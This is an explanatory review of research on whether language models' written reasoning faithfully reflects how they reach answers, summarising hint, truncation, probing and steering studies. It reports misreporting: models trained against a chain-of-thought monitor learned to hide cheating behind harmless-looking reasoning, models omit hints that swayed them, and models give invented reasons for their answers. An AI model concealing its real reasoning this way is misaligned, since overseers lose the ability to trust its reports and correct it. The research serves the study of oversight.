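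Random guessing is a weak baseline here. An agent heading for a goal in one corner will repeat the same one or two moves, so a probe that detected only the general direction would do much better than chance. To show that the model has a plan like the Sokoban agent's, researchers would have to change the predicted route in the activations and see whether the model followed the new one.

Success at a game is even weaker evidence of internal planning, because a model can plan in writing. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) gave pictures of mazes to models that can process images. The models converted each picture into a written grid, then listed possible paths step by step, using thousands of tokens on mazes that a person can solve in seconds. When a path was too long to work out within the token limit, they stopped without solving the maze.

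## Is a chain of thought like thinking aloud?

A model that solves a maze by listing paths leaves a record of its planning, much as a chess player does by thinking aloud. Both produce the words while still working on the problem, so neither has to reconstruct the steps from memory. But both records can leave steps out. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in a later step without mentioning the change.

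Psychologists trust think-aloud protocols partly because Ericsson and Simon had a theory of how people produce them. Much of that theory doesn't apply to language models, so chains of thought need to be tested separately.

### Coding reasoning traces like protocols

Researchers can sort the parts of a model's reasoning into categories, much as psychologists do with transcripts of people thinking aloud. In the 1980s Alan Schoenfeld devised a well-known set of categories from hundreds of hours of videotape of students and mathematicians thinking aloud. He divided their work into episodes of reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying, and later added monitoring. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) added an eighth category for stating the answer, and applied the scheme to 15 models' solutions to 100 mathematics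 problems. GPT-5 labelled all 410,991 sentences, and its labels matched human labels on 86 percent of a sample of 7,067.

In the reasoning models, analysis was most common early, implementation in the middle, and verification toward the end. Exploration made up 9 percent of DeepSeek-R1's text and verification 10 percent, compared with 3 and 5 percent for GPT-4o, which doesn't write a long trace before answering. After exploring an idea, models that reached a correct solution were more likely to monitor their progress or analyse the problem again. Models that failed tended to carry on calculating or finish too soon.

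However, a label describes only what a sentence looks like. "Let me check this" would get the same label whether or not the check could have changed the answer. Models can also learn the overall pattern by imitation. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, had nearly the same mix of episodes as DeepSeek-R1, which is hundreds of times larger.

Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, compared GPT-4.1's text with 630 remarks that ten students had made while thinking aloud about chemistry problems. They asked the model to play a novice and supply the next remark. When a student had said only "Two atoms", the model wrote out a solution in several steps. Its remarks were longer than the students' and followed more smoothly from what came before, especially when the prompt described the problem in more detail. The model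 also overestimated the students' success. With the shorter prompt, it put their chance of getting the next step right at 69 percent on average, but they succeeded only about 36 percent of the time.

Borchers and colleagues attribute the smoothness of GPT-4.1's thinking aloud to its training on polished solutions and to its not having the limited working memory that makes people pause and break off. GPT-4.1 was playing a part, so the experiment is better evidence about the style of thinking aloud it has learned than about how it solves problems itself.

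### A record that can do some of the work

In Ericsson and Simon's theory, a person who thinks aloud voices what is already in short-term memory. A language model has no comparable store of a few items to put into words. Each forward pass carries out many computations at once, and Barez and colleagues argue that a single line of reasoning can describe at most one of the routes that led to an answer. They cite Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Anyone who learned arithmetic at school could have given that explanation without knowing anything about the model, so under Nisbett and Wilson's observer control it isn't evidence that the model observed its own computation.

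Training shapes the text as well. Models learn from explanations that people wrote for readers, and developers then reward some outputs over others. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the reward depended partly on a monitor that read the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat. An audience may affect people too, as Russo and colleagues suspected, but psychologists don't reward participants over thousands of trials for satisfying a listener.

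The most important difference is that a model's text becomes part of its input. A closer human comparison is someone multiplying two large numbers on paper. They write down partial results because they can't hold them all in mind, then look back at them, so the writing is part of the calculation as well as a record of it. If someone secretly changed a digit, the answer would probably change too.

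### Does the text affect the answer?

If people perform differently when they think aloud than when they work in silence, that is a sign of reactivity and counts against the report. For a model, a large difference between answering with and without written reasoning can count in the report's favor. If a model does much better with written reasoning, the text may contain intermediate results that the model needs, in which case it probably reflects at least part of how the model reached its answer. If the model does equally well without the text, it may have had the answer from the start and written a justification for it.

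Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made this comparison with a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They also ran a truncation test, cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and asking for an answer immediately. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence, the rest of the text hasn't changed that answer. The table shows four of the eight sets. In the last column, 0 would mean that the answer was the same wherever they cut the text, and higher numbers mean that it depended on more of the text.

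| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Dependence on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA, and less than 10 percent of the time on ARC Easy. How much the reasoning improves accuracy isn't a reliable guide to how much the answers depend on it. On LogiQA, the reasoning hardly improved accuracy, yet the answers depended on it more than they did on any other task except AQuA. It evidently corrected many answers there and made a nearly equal number wrong.

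In a corruption test, researchers insert a mistake into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. One AQuA problem states that 30 percent of an imaginary population own a television, and that 24 percent of those owners have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2 percent of the population own at least four. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24 to 20 in its reasoning, it calculated 6 percent instead. The answer options didn't include 6 percent, and the model chose 4.67 percent. A person working on paper might make the same error if someone changed a figure while they weren't looking.

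Text could also help just by giving the model more forward passes, whatever the words mean. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy. Paraphrasing the reasoning also made little difference, which is evidence against a code hidden in the wording. Later results are less clear. Barez and colleagues cite one experiment in which models learned to use meaningless filler tokens to solve additional problems, and another in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as those trained on correct reasoning. A model may therefore need the tokens even if the words don't describe what it is doing.

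These tests can mislead in both directions. An edited trace may change the answer only because it is so unlike the model's normal writing. An answer may also stay the same after truncation because the network has a second way to reach it, which it uses when researchers remove the first. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning on questions where they already had a strong belief, and that unfaithful reasoning was more common where their beliefs were weak. A stable answer therefore doesn't directly show that the reasoning is false.

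Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted a new thought into the reasoning of three models. For instance, when a model had to list the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, it almost always included Einstein. The researchers added a sentence to its reasoning that said to avoid Einstein and gave either a mild reason (pseudoscientists had misused his name) or a hostile one (hatred of humans). Across 50 such lists, the expected item normally appeared more than 99 percent of the time. After the insertion, it appeared between 7 and 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and the reason.

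They then asked the models why they had left the item out. The models gave the inserted reason in 14 to 71 percent of replies when it was mild, but in only 1 to 18 percent when it was hostile. In the remaining replies they offered different explanations, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. People's retrospective reports are unreliable partly because people forget, but forgetting can't fully explain this result. One reply described the inserted instruction in detail, so that model could evidently still read it. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because Hao and colleagues asked the question after all 30,000 altered runs, including those in which the item was still on the list.

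### The hint test

Truncation and corruption can show that the text affects the answer, but not whether something else affects it too. To look for other influences, researchers use the hint test, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. In one version, the correct option was always in the same position in a series of example questions. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position for a new question, even when it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent and that the models' explanations never mentioned the position, just as the shoppers who favoured the rightmost stockings didn't mention it.

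Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a typical modern procedure:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that favours a wrong option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to that option.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

$$\text{acknowledgement rate} = \frac{\text{switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

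Nisbett and Wilson could only estimate how many of their students a word pair had influenced, but researchers can ask a model the same question with and without the hint. The test is still imperfect because any change to a prompt can change a borderline answer, and some of the changed answers will match the hint by chance.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, and hints changed the answer 10,276 times. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8 percent, nearly twice that in the earlier study. Young suggests that the difference is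 due to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

The definition matters a great deal. Young scored the same traces in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other accepted any trace containing certain phrases, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and sent only the remaining traces to a panel of three models.

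| Hint | Claude as judge | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but in many of them the judge didn't think the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. The professor hint is therefore the most openly acknowledged influence if we count mentions, but the second most hidden if we count only the traces that the judge thought relied on it.

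Reasoning traces are much more informative than final answers. In a cruder keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the traces and 28.6 percent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. In a second paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young classified 10,506 cases in which a model followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 percent, words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, and in 11.8 percent they appeared in neither. An answer is more like an explanation written for a listener than like thinking aloud. It may leave out the hint just to be brief, but anyone who can read only the answer will still miss most of these influences.

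Real influences are often subtler than a planted answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. For example, a model might be asked for its view on a county vote about resettling refugees, with a clue to the user's politics in its input. The clue was either a direct summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history. It came either in the user's message or through a tool that the model had supposedly called. The researchers measured how often a decision to tailor the answer appeared in the reasoning, looking only at answers that matched the user's preference.

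All 15 models recorded this decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when it came from a tool than from a user message. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close this gap. However, only about half of the answers matched the preference, and some of those would presumably have matched it anyway, so the models didn't always have a decision to record.

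### What an unmentioned hint means

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses an incomplete account with a false one. No short text can list everything that affected an answer. When they ran the test on three small models, at least 80 percent of the traces failed. Replacing the failed traces with three dots changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many of their settings, so some of the supposedly unfaithful reasoning was helping to produce the answer.

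They also sampled the same questions repeatedly. A model that sometimes omits a hint for brevity should mention the hint in other samples. With the professor hint, the chance that Gemma 3 4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 traces rose to nearly 90 percent, but the chance stayed below 50 percent for the two Llama models. For other kinds of hint, the chance rose little.

The 90 percent figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If a model mentioned a hint in just 13 percent of its traces, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be

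$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

This shows that the model can mention the hint, but someone monitoring it will usually read only one trace.

Zaman and Srivastava also estimated how much of a hint's influence passed through the written reasoning, and found that some did even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. A model might, for example, write down only the facts that favour the hinted option and then draw its conclusion from them. The text would then be part of how the model reached its answer, but a reader wouldn't learn why the model chose those facts. Ericsson and Simon's defence of think-aloud protocols didn't extend to causes either.

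### Opposite answers and similar reasons

Researchers can also look for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 4,834 pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where the correct answers must differ. When asked whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always answered no, and in one response it correctly stated that the two were in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. The reason it gave in one of these was that such a comparison makes no sense between continents.

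Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if a model did much worse on one version and its errors fitted a general bias toward yes or no on questions of that type. The rate was 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Claude's low rate is compatible with its poor result on the hint test because Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all the pairs, most of which the model answered consistently, while Chen and colleagues divided only by the answers that a hint had changed.

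A different wording might also lead the model to recall different facts, and it could then reason faithfully from each set. Arcuschin and colleagues think a hidden leaning is more likely, partly because probes could detect some of it before the reasoning began. They consider consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning, since a model can give consistent answers for reasons it never writes down.

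*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the reasoning behind opposite answers more directly. Eight models answered 200 factual questions after seeing a document that contained a wrong answer. In one version, a model also gave its own answer before seeing the document. In another, it was told to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, all about obscure facts, a model accepted the document's claim in one version and rejected it in the other.

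The reasoning for these opposite answers had an average similarity of 0.784, on a scale where 1 means identical. That is about 96 percent of the 0.817 average for cases where a model gave the same answer in both versions. Reasoning about unrelated questions scored 0.140. In one case, the document described the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote both times that Seki had discovered a comet and taught guitar, but it accepted the document's claim once and rejected it once.

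This suggests that most of the text displays what the model knows and doesn't explain its decision. But the similarity score mainly reflects the subject matter, and a single "not" can reverse a conclusion without changing the score much. Before comparing the traces, Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge". The models were deciding which source to trust, so those phrases may have contained the reasons that differed. Only GPT-4o's reasoning clearly changed with its answer, though the evidence comes from just 12 cases. The models' ratings of their own confidence were somewhat more useful. On obscure facts, models that gave lower ratings were more likely to follow the document.

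### When a model can't do without the text

Following a hint takes almost no computation because a model can copy the suggested letter in a single forward pass. The hint test therefore examines a case where reasoning is least necessary. According to Barez and colleagues, defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring argue that hard problems are different because the model has to use the text to reach its answer. Harmful behaviour may also require a lot of planning. Barez and colleagues cite work in which chains of thought revealed that models were cheating during training, before anyone rewarded them for hiding it.

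The star graphs illustrate this argument. Models that wrote out the route could trace much longer branches than models that answered in a single forward pass. If a model can trace the longer branches only when it writes out the route, some of the work must depend on the extra tokens. Researchers could then replace one point on the written route and see whether the model continued from the new point. If it did, the text would be serving as the plan and not just giving the model more time.

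Even then, the text might not contain every plan. A model could write out a long route and still make shorter plans silently, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its rhymes. Which plans are short enough to make silently also depends on the model. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their written reasoning on most of the tasks they studied, and that in simple addition the reasoning was less faithful on easier problems. A more capable model may therefore not need a chain of thought that another model needs to solve the same problem.

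## Is the answer settled before the written reasoning reaches it?

Cutting or altering a chain of thought can show whether the final answer depends on the text, but not when the model arrived at that answer. To find out, researchers compare how early the answer can be read from the activations with how early it can be read from the text. If it can be read from the activations much earlier, the model may have already settled on the answer while still writing reasoning that appears to work toward it.

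An early answer in the activations could mean three things. Suppose a model has written one sentence about a multiple-choice question, and a probe already predicts that it will choose option B. The model may have an early guess that later reasoning could still overturn. It may have already decided, so that nothing it writes next will change the answer. Or it may have a plan of the steps to come, such as which options to rule out first. People can have a plan without an answer, as when they start counting the coins in a jar, or an answer without a plan, as when they recognise a face.

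### Three ways to track an answer

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tracked the answers of two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. Both models answered questions from MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recalling facts, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning. Every question had four options. The researchers used three methods to predict the model's final choice from the first part of its reasoning:

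- An attention probe read the activations of all the tokens so far. Such a probe learns which tokens to give the most weight.
- The researchers cut off the reasoning and forced the model to answer immediately.
- A monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, received only the text so far. Its instructions were to name an option if the text leaned toward one, to reply "N/A" otherwise, and not to solve the question itself.

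On R1's MMLU answers, the best attention probe averaged 88 percent accuracy across all positions in the text. A linear probe that read one token at a time scored only 32 percent, and an attention probe trained on random labels scored 28 percent, about chance. So the answer is present in the activations but not at every token, and a probe that reads a single token can easily miss it.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor could identify the answer only later. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability of more than 90 percent from the first step. R1 nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, meaning that the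 model keeps writing as if it were deliberating, without revealing that it is already confident of an answer.

On GPQA, all three methods started much lower and improved together, particularly for R1. To measure the gap between the activations and the text, Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply the accuracy of each method rose over the course of the reasoning:

$$\text{gap} = |\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}|.$$

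Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80 to 95 percent, while the monitor's rises from 20 to 95 percent. The gains are .15 and .75, so the gap is .60. If both rise from 40 to 90 percent, the gap is zero. (The actual calculation averages the difference over short stretches of the reasoning.)

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | .417 | .505 |
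| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | .012 | .010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | .435 | .334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | .227 | .185 |

R1's gap was about 35 times larger on the easy questions than on the hard ones. But a gap near zero doesn't show that the text revealed the answer as soon as the activations contained it, because the measure compares slopes. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also score zero, and on GPQA the probe and the forced answers did stay somewhat ahead. Part of the gap on MMLU may also come from the monitor's instructions, which allowed it to name an option only if the text leaned toward one, even though anyone who knew what "New World Order" meant could have predicted R1's answer from the question alone.

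Smaller models showed less sign of settling on an answer before their written reasoning reached it. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment on four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained on R1's output. The probes' average accuracy rose from 55 percent for the smallest to 73 percent for the largest, compared with 88 percent for R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters. A larger model is more likely to have memorised the relevant fact and less likely to need written reasoning to find it.

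If R1's later reasoning on MMLU contributes little, skipping it should barely reduce accuracy. When the researchers stopped R1 once the probe was 95 percent confident and used the probe's prediction as the answer, they saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy.

### What backtracking reveals

A model that writes "wait" or "actually" seems to be changing its mind. If it wrote these words just as often when the answer in its activations never changed, they would not reflect a real change of mind. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every reasoning step that corrected, questioned or suddenly revised something earlier. They then picked out the 215 of R1's 522 MMLU chains in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or higher throughout.

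In these steady chains, 2.0 percent of the steps were turns of this kind, compared with 4.5 percent in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6 percent. Backtracking is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but weaker evidence than the paper's summary suggests. The summary says such turns occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief, yet the steady chains still had about half as many per step as the others. Hard questions may also produce both low confidence and frequent backtracking, even if no particular "wait" marks a change of mind.

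Sometimes the text and the activations changed together. On a question about a line of Python code, R1 first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it turned to the rules of Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to a different option. Across all its MMLU chains, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a jump in the probe's confidence as at other times. This didn't hold on GPQA, GPT-OSS showed a different pattern, and the results depended heavily on how many steps the researchers counted as close together. The word "wait" therefore doesn't reliably show when an internal answer changes.

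### Answers before the first word of reasoning

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested whether a probe could predict a model's answer before the model had written anything. They gave five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about Iwo Jima and an iPhone contained an anachronism. The probe read a single position, the colon after "Let's think step by step". They scored the probe by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen "yes" case above a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of .5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table shows the results for the largest model, Gemma 2 9B.

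| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | .999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | .996 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | .956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | .878 |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, the task where the model benefited most from writing out its reasoning. It also did worst on this task in the other four models, but each of them gained more from written reasoning on some other task. How much a model gains from writing out its reasoning is therefore only a rough guide to how well the probe can read its answer beforehand.

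To test whether the probe's direction affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the activations at every token the model wrote, pushing the model from a correct answer toward the opposite one. This changed the answer more often than equally strong pushes in random directions did. A strong random push can make a model answer at random, which alone changes about half of its answers to yes-or-no questions.

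The reasoning often changed along with the answer. When asked whether it was plausible for Lionel Messi to shoot a free throw, one steered model wrote that Messi was a basketball player and answered yes. Another correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit at a stand, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest. In a random sample of 200 steered responses, a judging model found 47 that gave a false reason for the new answer, like the first example, and 40 whose answer contradicted the text, like the second. More than half, 108, contained both false statements and a conclusion that didn't follow, so strong steering evidently damaged the models' reasoning in general.

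Cox and colleagues also note that their steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have biased the choice of that last word directly. When they tried the method on a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, it changed barely more answers than random steering did. This was true even for anachronisms, where the probe could still predict the answer beforehand. They suggest that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason in text rely more on what they write.

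### Choosing a tool and justifying the choice

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) had more success in steering reasoning models. Their paper, *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether a model would call a tool, such as a search function or a weather service, or reply without one. Linear probes on activations from just before the first token of reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC above .90 for both Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks, and above .95 in three of the four model-benchmark pairs. The probes became less accurate about 5 percent of the way into the reasoning but were nearly perfect by the end.

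A classifier that read only the prompt might also predict the decision well, because some prompts list no tools and others list only tools that don't fit the request. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80 percent of the time, but with only two possible decisions, chance alone would produce agreement about half the time.

To test causation, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the models toward or away from a tool call, using the average difference between activations recorded before a call and those recorded before a reply without one. They report that 7 to 79 percent of decisions flipped, depending on the model and benchmark. The table gives the rates at the strongest settings, with 100 examples in each direction.

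| Model | Benchmark | Call suppressed | Call induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering along an unrelated true-or-false direction flipped no decisions at all, so the effect isn't due to disturbance in general.

When the decision flipped, the model often justified the new one in its written reasoning. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it noted the same problem, decided that the user might be asking for the song through this function, and set the volume to 100. Two language models judged how the text had changed in each example. They agreed on a label for 58 of the When2Call examples in which Qwen3-4B switched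 to calling a tool. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts or user intentions to support the call, and in the other 5 it had acknowledged an obstacle but dismissed it. These explanations resemble those of the students who named Tide after memorising "ocean-moon" and said it was because of how the box looked.

It is less clear that the decision came first. Esakkiraja and colleagues calculated their steering direction from activations before the reasoning, but they also applied it while the model was reasoning. The steering may have pushed the model to write arguments for using a tool, and those arguments may then have produced the call. This would explain why, at the strongest setting, steering Qwen3-4B toward a tool on When2Call flipped 62 percent of decisions when the model reasoned first but only 29 percent when it didn't. If the direction acted only on a decision already in place,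 reasoning shouldn't make the model so much easier to steer. Researchers could separate the two explanations by steering only up to the first token of reasoning.

### Decisions that form late

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied another decision about whether to act and got a different result. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and had to decide whether to speak up, for example to correct a mistake, or stay silent. Before the model began reasoning, a linear probe on its activations predicted the decision with an AUC of .664. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation scored .631, so the activations added very little. The probe did no better a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, but at the end its AUC was .976.

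They also trained a version of the model to decide immediately, without reasoning. A probe on the prompt scored .997 for that version, compared with .621 for the words alone. This makes the reasoning model's low early score more convincing, because the same kind of probe at the same position can find a decision when there is one.

The flat stretch in the middle is harder to interpret because Mendi and Bent's probes read one token at a time. Boppana and colleagues found that such probes nearly failed on R1 until the very end of its reasoning, even though an attention probe could read the answer from the start. The high score at the end may simply reflect the conclusion, which the model has usually written by then. Mendi and Bent did find a modest early signal in the activations, beyond what could be predicted from the text, when they used full conversations instead of the three-line extracts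 in their main test.

The model's behaviour is better evidence that the reasoning mattered. Without reasoning, the original Qwen3-8B spoke in 98.9 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. With reasoning, it did so in 23.2 percent, though it also missed many more occasions when it should have spoken. Mendi and Bent replaced part of the reasoning with neutral filler and found that losing the normal format was enough to push the model back toward speaking almost every time. The content also had a modest but statistically reliable effect, since keeping the first half of the real reasoning moved the model's decisions back toward those it made with the full text.

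An answer can also come late because the task has no shortcut. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* examined 12 kinds of task with a probe that transforms the activations at one token and passes them through the model's own final step. In one task, a model had to say whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times in a sequence. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on such tasks counted the digits one by one in its text. The probe's accuracy stayed at chance until the model had counted the last digit, then exceeded 90 percent. In another task, the model had to determine whether a path connected two points, and the probe could read the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop.

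Without written reasoning, models did no better than chance on either task, so the probe is unlikely to have missed an early answer. On easier questions, however, the paper found some early information about the answer, which it attributes to rough pattern matching rather than a precise plan.

### The sentence that settles the answer

None of these probes shows when an answer stops changing. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested this directly by forcing the model to answer after every sentence. Let $p_i$ be the model's confidence in the answer it gives after sentence $i$. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises this confidence the most:

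$$i^* = \arg\max_i\,(p_i - p_{i-1}).$$

In 3,119 mathematics solutions by GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually accounted for most of the model's shift from uncertainty to its final answer. The size of this gap is the notable finding, since every chain of thought has a largest rise.

The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Across four sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science, Gemma 4 26B usually reached it after 13 to 23 percent of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68 percent. Boppana and colleagues had found that problem difficulty made a large difference. The two results may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues excluded the easiest problems, those that a model could solve without reasoning.

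Before the boundary, models sometimes held other answers with high confidence and then dropped them. GPT-OSS-20B's solutions averaged 688 tokens when they included such a discarded answer and 306 when they didn't. After the boundary, the model often kept checking and hedging, but the forced answer almost always stayed the same. Scalena and colleagues call this later text epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

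They checked this by corrupting numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. The model kept its answer in 61 percent of cases when they altered 20 percent of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95 percent when they altered the same share after it. When they altered half of the numbers, the figures were 27 and 72 percent.

The comparison is biased towards finding that the later text doesn't matter, because the two conditions weren't equivalent. In the first, the researchers removed everything after the boundary, so the model had only corrupted work to use. In the second, the model could still use the correct work up to the boundary. The later text must also have some effect, since altering half of its numbers changed more than a quarter of the answers. The model may use that text to check its answer, keeping the answer when the text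 is correct and changing it when the text contains errors.

A forced answer is also only an estimate of what the model has decided, because the model might have changed it after more reasoning. Scalena and colleagues describe their result as the answer the model would commit to if forced at that point. On these problems, though, the model normally gives the same answer after all its checking, so the boundary is still good evidence of a settled decision.

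### The decision or the next word

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, November 2026) raises the main objection to reading decisions from activations. A model weighing several candidates writes their names as it goes. Just before it writes "Ben", its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that word. If Ben also turns out to be the final answer, a probe will appear to have read a decision when it has only read the next word.

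The test used artificial puzzles in which the model had to pick one of several candidates. In the conclusion of Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning, a probe recovered the final answer with an accuracy of .182 sixteen tokens before the model named it, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to .393 four tokens before and .857 one token before.

Han and colleagues then looked at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, in puzzles where it hadn't yet named the right one. At that position the next name and the final answer are always different. They trained one probe to predict the next name and another to predict the final answer, and subtracted from each the accuracy expected from guessing. Guessing is slightly easier for the next name, because it can't be the right candidate, which leaves one fewer option. They call the difference the emission gap:

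$$(.966 - .234) - (.221 - .186) = .732 - .035 \approx .70.$$

The probe for the next name did far better than guessing, while the probe for the final answer did barely better. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was .575. To check whether the final-answer probe could detect an answer, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the correct candidate to Qwen3.5-4B's activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy from .221 to .317, so the probe could detect that kind of signal. However, a model might store its answer in a different form, and the probe read only one token.

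Han and colleagues also found a case where this problem doesn't arise. Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions with its reasoning switched on, and this time they used an attention probe that covered all the text so far. They again looked only at positions where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. In one middle layer, the next-option probe beat its baseline by .230, and the final-answer probe beat its baseline by .628. The final-answer probe was well above its baseline even before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's answer 80 percent of the time and the correct answer 12 percent of the time, so it was tracking the model's answer rather than solving the questions.

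Han and colleagues can't explain why the order reversed, because the model, the task, the positions and the type of probe all changed between the experiments. They tried to run both models on both tasks with the same method, but the probes for the next name didn't train reliably on the puzzles, and the researchers reported no accuracies for those cases.

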